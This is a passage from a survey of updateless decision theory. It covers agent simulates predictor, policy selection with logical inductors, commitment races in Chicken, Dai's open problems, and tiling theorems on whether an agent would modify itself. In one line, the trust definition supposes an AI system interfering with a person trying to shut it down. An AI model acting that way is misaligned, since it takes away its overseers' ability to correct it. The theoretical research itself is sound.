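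*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version that uses PA and ZFC, a set theory strong enough to prove PA sound. The predictor searches ZFC's proofs up to length N and fills the box only if she finds a proof that the agent takes one box. Like modal UDT, the agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and searches all of PA's proofs for each one.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can establish its result by going through it.
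2. If she fills the box, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for that payoff first, so it takes both.
3. If she leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and proves nothing better for either action. The agent takes both.
4. ZFC can prove all this in a few steps, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes both, and she leaves the box empty.

The agent wins if the two searches are swapped, so that the predictor searches all of PA's proofs and the agent searches only ZFC's proofs up to length N. The agent can't complete the predictor's endless search to learn its result, but it can prove in ZFC that PA proves it takes one box if and only if it does take one box. Taking one box therefore provably yields $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent still knows a great deal about the predictor, but it knows how the prediction depends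 on its own choice.

A commenter argued that the losing agent might be right to take both boxes, because an agent reasoning in PA doesn't know the predictor's stronger theory is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves taking one box yields nothing, without also proving it yields the million.

In 2011, one participant had suggested that the agent might prove that relying on any long proof leads to only $1,000, and so use only short ones. Slepnev replied that his agent could find that proof but not act on it. The harm comes from using the simulation's result, and his rule did not let the agent ignore a result it had found.

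### Is the problem fair?

In a fair problem, payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do. Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem* (2018) suggests that agent simulates predictor is not fair, because the predictor can foresee the choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. Two agents that both take one box can get different amounts if the predictor can follow how one decides but not how the other does. In the discussion, Slepnev agreed that the problem did not seem fair in spirit. He had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Agent simulates predictor fits none of them, and he had found no such class for ordinary programs.

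Repetition makes the problem look fairer. Suppose the agent plays a long series of rounds, and the predictor is a logical inductor (an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time) with access to every earlier round. If an agent always takes one box, the predictor eventually learns this whatever the agent's source code, so only the agent's policy matters.

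Dai saw little use in excluding the problem, because it is a simple version of a difficulty that arises in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes an example in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a number. If the numbers add up to no more than 10, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would get it nothing, so it ends up with less because it can predict her. The game seems unfair by the usual definition, but calling it unfair doesn't help an agent that has to bargain with people who know how it thinks.

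### Choosing the policy early

Dai had proposed a remedy, UDT2, on a mailing list in 2011. In UDT2, an early stage of the agent, which has done little computing, chooses how later stages will act on whatever they compute. This is called logical updatelessness, meaning updatelessness about mathematical facts. The agent may calculate the predictor's answer, but it treats that answer the way UDT 1.1 treats an observation, as an input to a policy it chose without knowing the input.

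In a variant of the counterfactual mugging, Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives even and odd a probability of one half each, so with the earlier stakes it values a policy of paying at $45. An agent that has computed the digit and found it even expects only to lose $10 by paying, so ordinary UDT gives it no reason to pay.

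Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives the idea a precise form with a logical inductor:

```
A(n):
    m = f(n), which is much smaller than n
    run the logical inductor for m stages
    choose the policy with the highest expected utility
        by the beliefs at stage m
        (or, with a small probability, a random policy)
    run the logical inductor on to stage n
    apply the policy to the beliefs at stage n
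```

A policy here is a program that takes the later beliefs as input and returns an action. If f is the base-2 logarithm and the agent can run a trillion stages, it commits to a policy after about 40 stages.

If the predictor in Agent simulates predictor has time for fewer stages than the agent's n but many more than f(n), she can reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. At the early stage the agent doesn't yet know her answer, so it can see that a policy of taking one box leads to a full box. The best policy depends on how she fills the box. If she fills it whenever the policy gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time and both the rest of the time, which adds $1,000 on those occasions, or about $50 on average. If she puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the best policy is to take one box every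 time.

An agent using the same method pays Omega in the mugging with the digit of π, provided that the early stage is too weak to compute the digit. It declines to pay in the termite case, because under the early beliefs no policy affects whether the house has termites. In another of Demski's examples, an agent's creator wanted it to plant flowers, so she examined its code and ran it only if it would predictably plant them. The agent loses something by planting, but less than it would by never having existed. The early stage chooses to plant if it does not yet know whether the agent exists. The method may fail if the designer has given the early stage axioms about itself, or sensory data from which it can infer that it exists.

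*Policy selection* doesn't get the agent across Troll Bridge. Demski's proof sketch, which he had not checked in detail, applies Löb's theorem to the early stage. As long as f(n) keeps growing, that stage eventually finds the proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and from then on it chooses policies that don't cross. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money favoured crossing. Demski expected a proof against crossing to ruin that trader at once, but agreed that someone should check.

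### Too early or too late

The results hold only if f(n) is well chosen. A slowly growing f lets the agent pay when the digit is easier to compute and deal with weaker predictors, but its early beliefs then take longer to become sensible. A logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that commits based on them might commit to nonsense. If it waits, it may have already calculated the digit by the time it commits.

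Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and immediately decide how to handle them. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested adding another layer, in which the agent decides at a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), how it should choose at stage f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, replied that each added layer gives the agent more protection against knowing too much, but leaves more of the decision to a stage at which it knows too little. Adding layers also leaves open how fast f should grow.

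Demski thinks the choice of how much an agent learns before committing should respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An agent that commits too early might give control to beings we don't think exist, because its initial beliefs gave them weight. But if it waits too long, it might miss chances to coordinate with distant agents that reason as it does.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also gives a deflationary answer to what "if I did otherwise" means. The agent can't swap other programs into the problem, as an outside observer can. But it can get something similar from ordinary conditional probabilities by going back to a stage before it knew its choice. Each early stage gives a somewhat different view of the problem, and Demski sees no single correct one. Some of these views seem to have most of the properties people want from counterfactuals.

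### When to act on the evidence

An updateless agent may use what it learns, and a problem from Demski and colleagues shows when it should. Omega still asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails, but the coin's bias is now equally likely to be anything from always tails to always heads. The agent sees some demonstration tosses before the toss that counts.

In version A, Omega bases the $100 on what the agent would have done after the demonstration it actually saw. Let h be the probability of heads in the light of that demonstration. A policy of paying after such evidence is then worth

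100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h

dollars, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. With a uniform prior over the bias, k heads in n tosses give h = (k + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads in ten tosses, h is 10/12 and the agent pays. After ten heads in ten, h is 11/12 and it refuses.

In version B, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of handing over the $10, added up over every demonstration it might have seen. A promise to pay after ten heads now also earns money when the demonstration comes out differently. Ten heads has a prior probability of 1/11, so the promise raises the chance of getting the $100 on tails by 1/11. Tails has a prior probability of one half, and the promise costs the agent $10 only if it sees ten heads and then another. It is worth

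1/11 × (0.5 × $100 − 11/12 × $10) ≈ $3.71.

Similar sums favour paying after any other demonstration, so the agent ignores the evidence and pays.

UDT 1.1 gives both answers. The agent acts on the demonstration in version A because Omega's reasoning takes it into account, and ignores it in version B because Omega's reasoning does not. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat their calculations in the same way, so that a bad starting point does little harm when nobody else's behaviour depends on it.

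A policy maps observations to actions, so choosing one requires a definition of what an agent observes when it calculates. A logical inductor's knowledge includes all its current prices, which are the probabilities it assigns to sentences, so its policy would have to map complete lists of prices to actions. But a sentence that states the whole list is far longer than any the inductor has priced so far, so the inductor has no probability for the observation it is about to make. Sam Eisenstat designed a modification that extends the probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues think the agent must meet further conditions before it can reason sensibly about its policies, but they offer only conjectures about what those conditions are.

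### Commitment races

Choosing early becomes more dangerous when other agents do it too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are these, with the agent's own first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. If the other driver knows an agent will respond this way, that driver has a reason to go straight, and the agent gets −1. The agent may get 1 instead if it commits to going straight and lets the other driver find out.

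Suppose an agent has thought about the game only briefly. It believes that if it commits, the other agent will yield with probability p. If it doesn't commit, it expects the other to go straight and leave it with −1. Committing is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, which is better than −1 if p is above 9/11 (about 82%). With p = 0.9, committing seems to be worth −0.1, so the agent commits. If the other agent has the same beliefs, it also commits, and each gets −10.

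If each agent had thought longer, it might have realized that the other was making the same calculation. But it might also have learned that the other had already committed, and then it would have swerved. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks. Daniel Kokotajlo described this as the commitment races problem in 2019. Dai had foreseen a version of it for UDT2 in 2017. He pointed out that rival builders of AI systems would each want to give the early stage less time than would otherwise be best, so that their own system could commit sooner and would be less likely to take the other's commitment into account.

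An agent can lose in this way without seeing the other's move. Reasoning roughly about what the other is likely to do may be enough, since that reasoning is a crude simulation. One objection is that a deterministic program's choice is already a mathematical fact, so an agent that calculates is discovering what it was always going to do, and neither agent commits first. Soto replied that neither agent knows that fact while it is deciding. If each believes that its choice, or even its way of thinking, affects what the other concludes, it has a reason to stop calculating early, which it would lack if it considered the other's choice independent of its own.

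### Revising the prior

In 2023, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, proposed open-minded updatelessness, which distinguishes between learning which of several known possibilities is actual and thinking of a new one. An open-minded agent ignores the first kind of discovery, as any updateless agent does. After the second kind, it works out what its prior would have been if it had thought of the possibility from the start, then uses that prior to choose its policy again.

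Suppose an agent has decided to pay Omega without considering No-mega, who gives $100 to those who would refuse to pay Omega. The agent then thinks of No-mega and decides that it should have assigned a 40% probability to meeting No-mega from the start. Refusing Omega is the better policy when that probability is above 31%, so the agent stops paying. Learning that the coin had landed heads would not have changed its policy.

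In Chicken, an open-minded agent that can still abandon a hasty commitment might do so when it realises that the other agent has the same incentives. But an opponent that foresees this has less reason to yield to the commitment. A defender of the proposal answered that if the agent knows of a specific way that others could punish its open-mindedness, it can include that in its revised prior and decide to stop revising. If it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to believe that open-mindedness will hurt it. That seems a reasonable rule for an agent that knows its prior is incomplete, but the agent must still judge when to stop from what it has thought of so far.

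### Would more capable agents coordinate?

In 2024, Soto argued against the view that superintelligent agents will avoid these conflicts because they will be updateless. An updateless agent does what looks best from its prior, and agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments. Acting on any piece of information can help an agent respond well, but it can also make the agent easier to exploit. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't remove this tradeoff, because others can exploit the decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and the agent gains nothing by learning if it doesn't.

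Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He argued that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn any fact and react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said that he had exaggerated for a general audience. His point was that the agent must still decide beforehand whether its actions should depend on a given fact, and it can decide wrongly. The correction clears up a misunderstanding about UDT, but it does not prevent the crash between two drivers with p = 0.9.

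Another commenter proposed a policy that discourages bullying. The agent first offers to settle the game with a shared coin toss that decides who swerves, which is worth 0 to each on average. If the other has instead committed to going straight, the agent also goes straight with probability s. The other then gets

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−10) = 1 − 11s,

which is less than 0 if s is above 1/11. With s = 0.1, the bully expects −0.1 and the agent −1.9, compared with −1 if it always swerved. A bully that foresees this does better to accept the coin toss.

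The policy works if both agents consider the coin toss fair. In less symmetric games, they may have different ideas of fairness and punish each other for departing from them. Soto saw no convincing reason why most superintelligences would settle on compatible ideas of fairness. He argued that greater intelligence may not help because the difficulty grows with it, just as a Go system that gets better at beating humans doesn't find it easier to beat a copy of itself.

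A more modest proposal is for an agent to be updateless about observations but update on all calculations. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays in the original counterfactual mugging. However, it refuses to pay when Omega uses a digit of π, and it takes both boxes in Agent simulates predictor, so the proposal leaves unsolved the problem that began the search. The commenter who proposed it accepted these failures, arguing that such cases are probably rare and that the agent could sometimes make a separate commitment. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation is not sharp, and that other agents might still gain by committing before they calculate. The proposal seems attractive for an agent that seldom meets others able to predict it, but it is weakest when agents that know each other's code bargain.

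### Dai's open problems

In 2023, Dai had listed the extension of commitment races to logical reasoning among UDT's unsolved problems. Several other problems on his list concern UDT's assumptions about the agent. UDT requires the agent's utility function to describe whole worlds, which excludes indexical values, those that refer to the person who has them. A man about to be copied may care equally about both future copies, but afterwards each may care only about himself, a change his earlier self would have wanted to prevent. UDT also assumes that the agent can read its own source code. People can't read theirs, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions are linked to those of others.

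Another problem, about mixed populations, resembles Dai's earlier case of a CDT program that profited among TDT entrants. Suppose that most agents use UDT and a few use CDT, nobody can tell which is which, and random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Let q be the share of UDT agents. If they cooperate, each expects 2q, and if they defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate when q is above ½. With the payoffs used throughout, a CDT agent then gets exactly 1 more than a UDT agent:

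| Share using UDT | UDT agents | UDT payoff | CDT payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Cooperate | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10% | Defect | 1 | 1 |

A CDT agent in the first population would lose by adopting UDT, so Dai asked why UDT counts as an advance. If agents multiplied according to their payoffs, the share using CDT would grow until cooperation was no longer worthwhile.

One reply was that the CDT agents gain because they are few and hidden, whatever decision theory they use. Suppose everyone uses UDT, but 1% of the agents are in red rooms and the rest are in blue rooms. If the red-room agents defect and the others cooperate, the red-room agents get 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, and the others get 1.98. The analogy is imperfect, because an agent that chose its policy before learning its room would reject this arrangement, which averages 1.99, while cooperation by everyone yields 2. CDT agents defect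 without any such arrangement, and UDT agents get no corresponding advantage when they are the minority.

Kosoy thought Dai was asking for something impossible. Suppose an ideal decision theory led to one definite outcome in every game. In Chicken, two agents using it would have to treat each other alike, for example by tossing a shared coin, and would get 0 on average. But any sensible agent swerves against a rock that always goes straight, so the rock would get 1 against the same agent and do better than the ideal theory. She concluded that results must depend on the agents' priors. In her unfinished approach, agents start by demanding their best possible outcome and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members ask for. Agents that lower their demands more slowly tend to get more.

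Dai replied that CDT's success raises doubt about which decision theory to adopt, while a rock's success doesn't, because a rock isn't a decision theory. He would also find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy considered that unavoidable, since no prior does best in every universe. She took her results as support for the ideas behind UDT, though not for any existing formal version. Dai wasn't persuaded, because he had seen too many promising approaches run into new problems, and he still thought UDT might have been a wrong turn.

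## 2025–2026: Whether an updateless agent would rewrite itself

An updateless agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it should have no reason to replace its decision procedure. This argument for UDT does not depend on how UDT agents fare against CDT agents. When Demski and colleagues set out to prove that claim in 2025, they knew of no published proof for any version of UDT.

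### From proof to probability

The Löbian obstacle keeps an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor that reasons in the same theory. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined a probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem to show that agents that reason with probabilities escape this obstacle. The counterpart would replace "PA proves φ" with "I give φ a probability of at least 90%", so a system that proves "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true" would also prove φ.

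Armstrong's counterexample takes φ to be a contradiction. The system assigns probability 1 to the contradiction's negation, and it can prove that this probability is very close to 1. If it can also prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives the contradiction a probability below 90%. The "if" part of the conditional is then provably false, so the system proves the conditional without proving the contradiction. An agent that reasons in PA cannot do the same, because refuting "PA proves a contradiction" would mean proving that PA is consistent.

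The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step where the system reasons about its own beliefs. Peano arithmetic can verify any of its own proofs exactly, but a system that assigns a sentence 90% probability may be certain only that it assigns more than 89.9%. The step fails because the proof's self-referring sentence has an exact threshold, and this margin can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

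All this requires a system with accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had recently shown that one can exist, in a paper announced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936, which says that a consistent theory able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their system satisfies this condition for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

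if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

The P inside the brackets is the system's own symbol for its probabilities. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below 30%. If the system gave it 29%, it would assign probability 1 to having given less than 30%, and therefore to the sentence itself. If it gave 31%, it would have to assign the sentence probability 0. The only stable value is exactly 30%. The system then assigns probability 1 to the value being extremely close to 30%, but gives a 30% chance that the value is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is 30% or higher.

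The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it does not provide a way to compute the probabilities. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* improves on this with a version that a program can approach through successive guesses. The condition above describes the system from outside. The system can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, but according to *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, it can't give any positive probability to the general claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy such a condition, a limit similar to Gödel's.

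*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out a drawback of the move to probability. FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, so agents that avoid the theorem lose that route to cooperation. Payor's lemma may offer another, since it supports a similar form of cooperation without using Löb's theorem. Under the lemma, if a system proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then it also proves φ.

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, which recruited people to work on tiling, explains why he did not give the agents reflective oracles. An agent with such an oracle can look up everything its successor will do, so its trust would not meet the Vingean principle. Demski mentions a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for agents that use logical induction, and says he hopes to improve on it. A reply below the post gives a further reason to abandon proof, which is that proving every action safe seems a worse goal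 than proving properties of the whole system, including that those properties tile.

### Removing the self-modifications

Demski and colleagues say that an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self, given the chance. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system that could interfere with a person trying to shut it down.

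In the model, the agent's memory counts as part of what it observes. Some actions are self-modifying, and each of these forces the agent to respond in particular ways to particular observations. Each self-modifying action also has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could modify its circuits with a soldering iron, or it could only pretend to solder.

Suppose the robot can charge its battery, pretend to solder, or really solder in the morning, and can water the plants or skip them in the evening. Under the policy "in the morning, solder so as to force watering, and in the evening, skip", the evening part never takes effect because the soldering overrides it. We get the effective policy by replacing the soldering with its double, pretending to solder, and replacing skipping with the forced response, watering. The result, "pretend to solder, then water",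 has the same outward behaviour and contains no self-modification. If the forced response is itself a self-modification, we repeat the procedure until none remain.

The procedure must give a single answer, so Demski and colleagues exclude problems where two modifications would force different responses or where modifications trigger each other forever. They also assume that an action can't change what the agent has already done and that every modification works with certainty.

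The theorem also assumes that the problem is fair. Under this assumption, called Policy Fairness, two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Any theorem of this kind needs a similar assumption, because otherwise the world could penalize agents for leaving their code alone.

The 2016 theorem of Everitt and colleagues excluded any predictor who reads the agent's code. Policy Fairness allows Newcomb's predictor to read it, as long as her response depends only on what the agent will do. Neither theorem covers cases where the agent is rewarded for the act of rewriting its code. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the 2016 result fails if the reward function endorses self-modification.

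### A theorem with nobody to trust

For UDT 1.1, which picks a whole policy at once, the proof is short. Let π_m be any policy that includes a self-modification, and let eff(π_m) be its effective policy.

1. eff(π_m) contains no self-modifications, so it is its own effective policy.
2. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy.
3. By Policy Fairness, E(u | π\* = π_m) = E(u | π\* = eff(π_m)).
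4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy without self-modification. UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The word "strictly" allows for ties. If pretending to solder is part of the best policy, really soldering may be just as good, and the theorem allows the agent to do either. This is harmless in the model because both lead to the same behaviour. The model also doesn't count savings in computation, so an agent would be indifferent to rewriting its code to run twice as fast with the same responses, although speed is one of the main reasons a real program might change itself.

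Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single maximization determines all of the robot's choices. The robot chooses its evening response in the morning, so it has no later decision to trust. Even if it repeats the calculation in the evening, it does no significant reasoning about its other self.

### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 sometimes has good reason to rewrite itself, even though it leaves a later decision open. In the two-button problem, an agent that expects to press red the second time also presses red the first time, and earns $5 instead of $10. If the agent could also modify itself so that it presses green now and is forced to press green again later, it would do so, because that earns $10.

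To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues assume Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action when the agent considers it separately. The two-button agent violates this assumption because it judges a single red press better than a single green one, even though pressing green both times is better than pressing red both times.

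With this assumption and Policy Fairness, a short argument shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself:

1. Suppose that at some observation, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one, so its actual policy takes that action.
2. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of that policy is equally good overall.
3. By Policy Coordination, the effective version's action at this observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying action.
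4. But that action is an ordinary one, which contradicts the supposition.

The agent trusts itself here because the theorem assumes that each action in a good policy also looks good when judged on its own. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and say that it explains little about how an agent can trust itself. They wanted a proof in which the agent reasons about how it will come to make its later choice.

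### Trusting a choice without knowing it

Their third theorem does this. For example, the robot's ordinary actions could have the expected utilities below. Pretending to solder is always worth 1 less than charging because it wastes some of the morning.

| | Waters in the evening | Skips in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Charges in the morning | 10 | 6 |
| Pretends to solder in the morning | 9 | 5 |

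The theorem uses five assumptions, which come to the following for the robot:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Soldering forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and the forced response is an ordinary action. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Soldering to force a response is worth the same as pretending to solder and giving that response anyway. |
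| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the evening response is the one in the best pair of actions, whichever that is, the robot expects at least the value of the best pair. |
| Action Coordination | The robot is certain that the evening response that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The robot is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, so its evening response will be the one that looks best by itself. |

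The last three assumptions concern descriptions such as "the response that looks best". The robot can know that its evening response will fit such a description without knowing whether that response is watering or skipping.

Let w(a, b) be the expected utility if the robot does a in the morning and b in the evening, where a is an ordinary action. Let f be the response that the soldering would force. Write J for "the evening response is the one in the best pair" and B for "the evening response is the one that looks best by itself". The proof is a chain:

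E(u | solder) = w(pretend, f) ≤ maxₐ w(a, f) ≤ maxₐ,ᵦ w(a, b) ≤ maxₐ E(u | a, J) = maxₐ E(u | a, B) = maxₐ E(u | a).

Here are the values for both kinds of soldering:

| Quantity | Forcing "skip" | Forcing "water" | How it follows from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldering | 5 | 9 | |
| Pretending, with the forced response | 5 | 9 | Equal, by Fine-Grained Fairness |
| Best morning action, with the forced response | 6 | 10 | Pretending is one of the options |
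| Best pair of actions | 10 | 10 | The forced response is one of the options |
| Best morning action, given J | 10 | 10 | No smaller, by Faith in Joint Argmax |
| Best morning action, given B | 10 | 10 | Equal, by Action Coordination |
| Best morning action | 10 | 10 | Equal, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The last row is the value of charging and leaving the evening choice open. Neither kind of soldering is worth more, so the robot has no reason to modify its circuits. The proof satisfies the Vingean principle because it never uses the fact that the robot will water the plants. The robot only needs to know the rule that produces its response, whereas Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent had to work out its successor's response to every observation.

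Action Coordination still excludes the two-button problem, where red looks best for the second press by itself but the best pair is green and green. An earlier version of the theorem had the stronger requirement that learning the response to one observation could never change which response to another was best, even when the first response was a poor one.

### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

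Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. It requires an agent to judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew that choice, even though it may not know what it will choose. They call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Suppose the robot lacks such accuracy. It is certain that the evening response will come from its own rule, but it hasn't done the calculation and gives only a 40% chance that the answer will be "water". Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, while soldering to force watering is worth 9. The robot therefore solders, even though it would have watered anyway by following its rule. It solders whenever it gives watering less than a 75% chance. If soldering reduced the payoff no more than charging does, any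 doubt would be enough. An agent with limited time to think always has some doubt of this kind, so it would tend to fix its later choices in advance whenever doing so reduced its payoff only slightly.

The assumptions are also hard to reconcile. The proof's expectations are conditional on actions the robot may not take, so they are defined only while the robot is uncertain what it will do. But a robot that knows its rule and can follow every consequence of what it knows would work out its response, and the expectations for all other responses would become 0/0. The theorem therefore describes an agent that knows how good the result of its calculation will be before it has finished calculating.

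Several steps in the chain also involve the robot's expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues assume these steps are valid. They suggest that the 2013 framework for beliefs about one's own probabilities could make this part of the proof rigorous, but no feasible computer could run that framework, so the improved theorem would still be unrealistic.

Allowing only one forced response per modification is another severe restriction. A real agent would edit its source code, and a single edit could change its response to almost everything. Demski and colleagues expect that a better proof could allow much more, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent that changes itself permanently never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

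*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives another reason to expect limits. It studies agents that accept a rewrite only after verifying that it is better. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, then uses those programs to derive a failure that better ways of scoring rewrites cannot remove. Its remedy is to bound the evaluation and consider only finitely many proposals. The robot's problem is easier because it starts with a list of modifications and knows exactly what each one does.

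Demski has since relaxed part of that assumption. His *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which self-modifying actions are no longer a separate class whose effects are certain. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of an embedded agent, which might damage its own hardware while doing something else. Demski considers the follow-up an incremental improvement, and the 2025 paper calls its own theorems "mathematical sketches".

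### Treating a calculation as an observation

A realistic version would need an agent that is uncertain about its own calculations, such as one that uses logical induction and treats its complete list of prices as its observation. However, an ordinary logical inductor does not assign probabilities today to the price lists it might have tomorrow.

Eisenstat's construction, Bayesian logical induction, supplies the missing probabilities. It divides sentences into small ones, which the market already prices, and large ones, which it doesn't. The small sentences keep their prices, apart from slight rounding so that only finitely many lists of prices are possible. The large ones get probabilities that make each day's price changes look like an ordinary Bayesian update. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's list will be Q, it must give every sentence its price in Q. Each sentence's price today must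 also equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose the agent gives a 50% probability to a certain digit of π being even, and tomorrow's list will give that claim either 95% or 20%. If x is the probability of the first list, then

0.95x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5,

so x = 0.4. With probabilities like these, the agent can consider today what it should do after each list. In the counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, it could decide in advance whether to hand over the $10 after a list that makes "even" very likely.

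The equation doesn't rule out bad answers, because an agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will equal today's also satisfies it (0.5 = 0.5). Such an agent gives any change in its prices probability zero, so it could not have planned what to do after one. Demski and colleagues conclude that beliefs about large sentences need more constraints than Eisenstat's construction imposes.

They suggest two conditions. The first is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. The second, proposed by Martín Soto, is that an agent should believe every instance of a general statement at least as strongly as the statement itself, however long the instance is. If it is 90% sure that every run of a program returns a small number, it should be at least 90% sure about a run whose input takes a million digits to write. This would let the agent apply what it has learned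 about the effects of its actions to sentences it has never assigned a probability.

Demski and colleagues also give a general condition for when UDT acts on new information, as it does in one version of the mugging with demonstration tosses. The agent's choice after one observation must have little effect on how likely the other observations are and on how well things go after them. They don't yet know how to guarantee the same for calculations. Soto and Demski had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but they didn't think it was very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. The new conditions are conjectures, and Demski and colleagues call their explanation of them very inadequate.

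### Errors that shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), an unreviewed web note, claims to remove the third theorem's need for perfect knowledge. It lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by some amount ε. The proof uses that assumption only once, and no later step magnifies the error, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. Errors in the other two assumptions about the agent's reasoning also add to the total without multiplying. With the robot at 40%, ε is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4, and its actual preference for soldering is 9 − 7.6 = 1.4.

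The note then has the agent face the same choices repeatedly and learn from the results. It uses a theory of bounded rationality that Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. In that theory, competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a specific reward. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get, until their records show they promised too much. The note argues that the agent's average shortfall from the best pair of actions therefore approaches zero, and so does its average preference for modifying itself.

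The agent can learn this without modifying itself. The robot can learn the value of soldering to force watering by pretending to solder and then watering, because the two are worth the same under Fine-Grained Fairness.

But an average that approaches zero still allows infinitely many mistakes. Suppose the robot wrongly prefers soldering on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 days it has made the mistake 100 times, or on 1% of days, and after a million days the rate has fallen to 0.1%. That would be a good record for most decisions, but it is much less reassuring when the robot is deciding whether to change itself permanently, because it may solder the first time it makes the mistake.

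The note also keeps several assumptions about the structure of the problem. All its main results retain fairness and the limit of one forced response per modification, as well as conditions on how accurately the agent learns about rewards. Beyond these, it offers three alternatives:

| Approach | Further assumptions | What the agent may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses | The agent's responses to the two observations are independent. One ordinary action is best whatever the other response is. The best available action is not a self-modification. | Nothing, if the assumptions hold |
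| Local domination | The action the agent settles on is at least as good as any other ordinary action, whatever the other response is, and it is not a self-modification. | The best policy overall |
| Exploration | The agent tries every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely. Each pair keeps the same average payoff. | Nothing in the long run |

The first two approaches assume that the best action is not a self-modification, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The remaining step is to prove that the agent's estimates come to reflect this fact.

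Independence is also a large assumption for an updateless agent. The note uses an example that fits the robot to show why the proof needs it. Suppose that if the robot waters in the evening, charging is worth 0.9 and pretending 0.8, and that if it skips, charging is worth 0.2 and pretending 0.1. Charging is better by 0.1 either way. But if a robot that charges always skips, and one that pretends always waters, charging looks worth 0.2 and pretending 0.8. This is the pattern of Newcomb's problem, with the robot's own evening response in place of the prediction. Such correlations are much of what distinguishes UDT from CDT, so a theorem that excludes them covers the easier cases.

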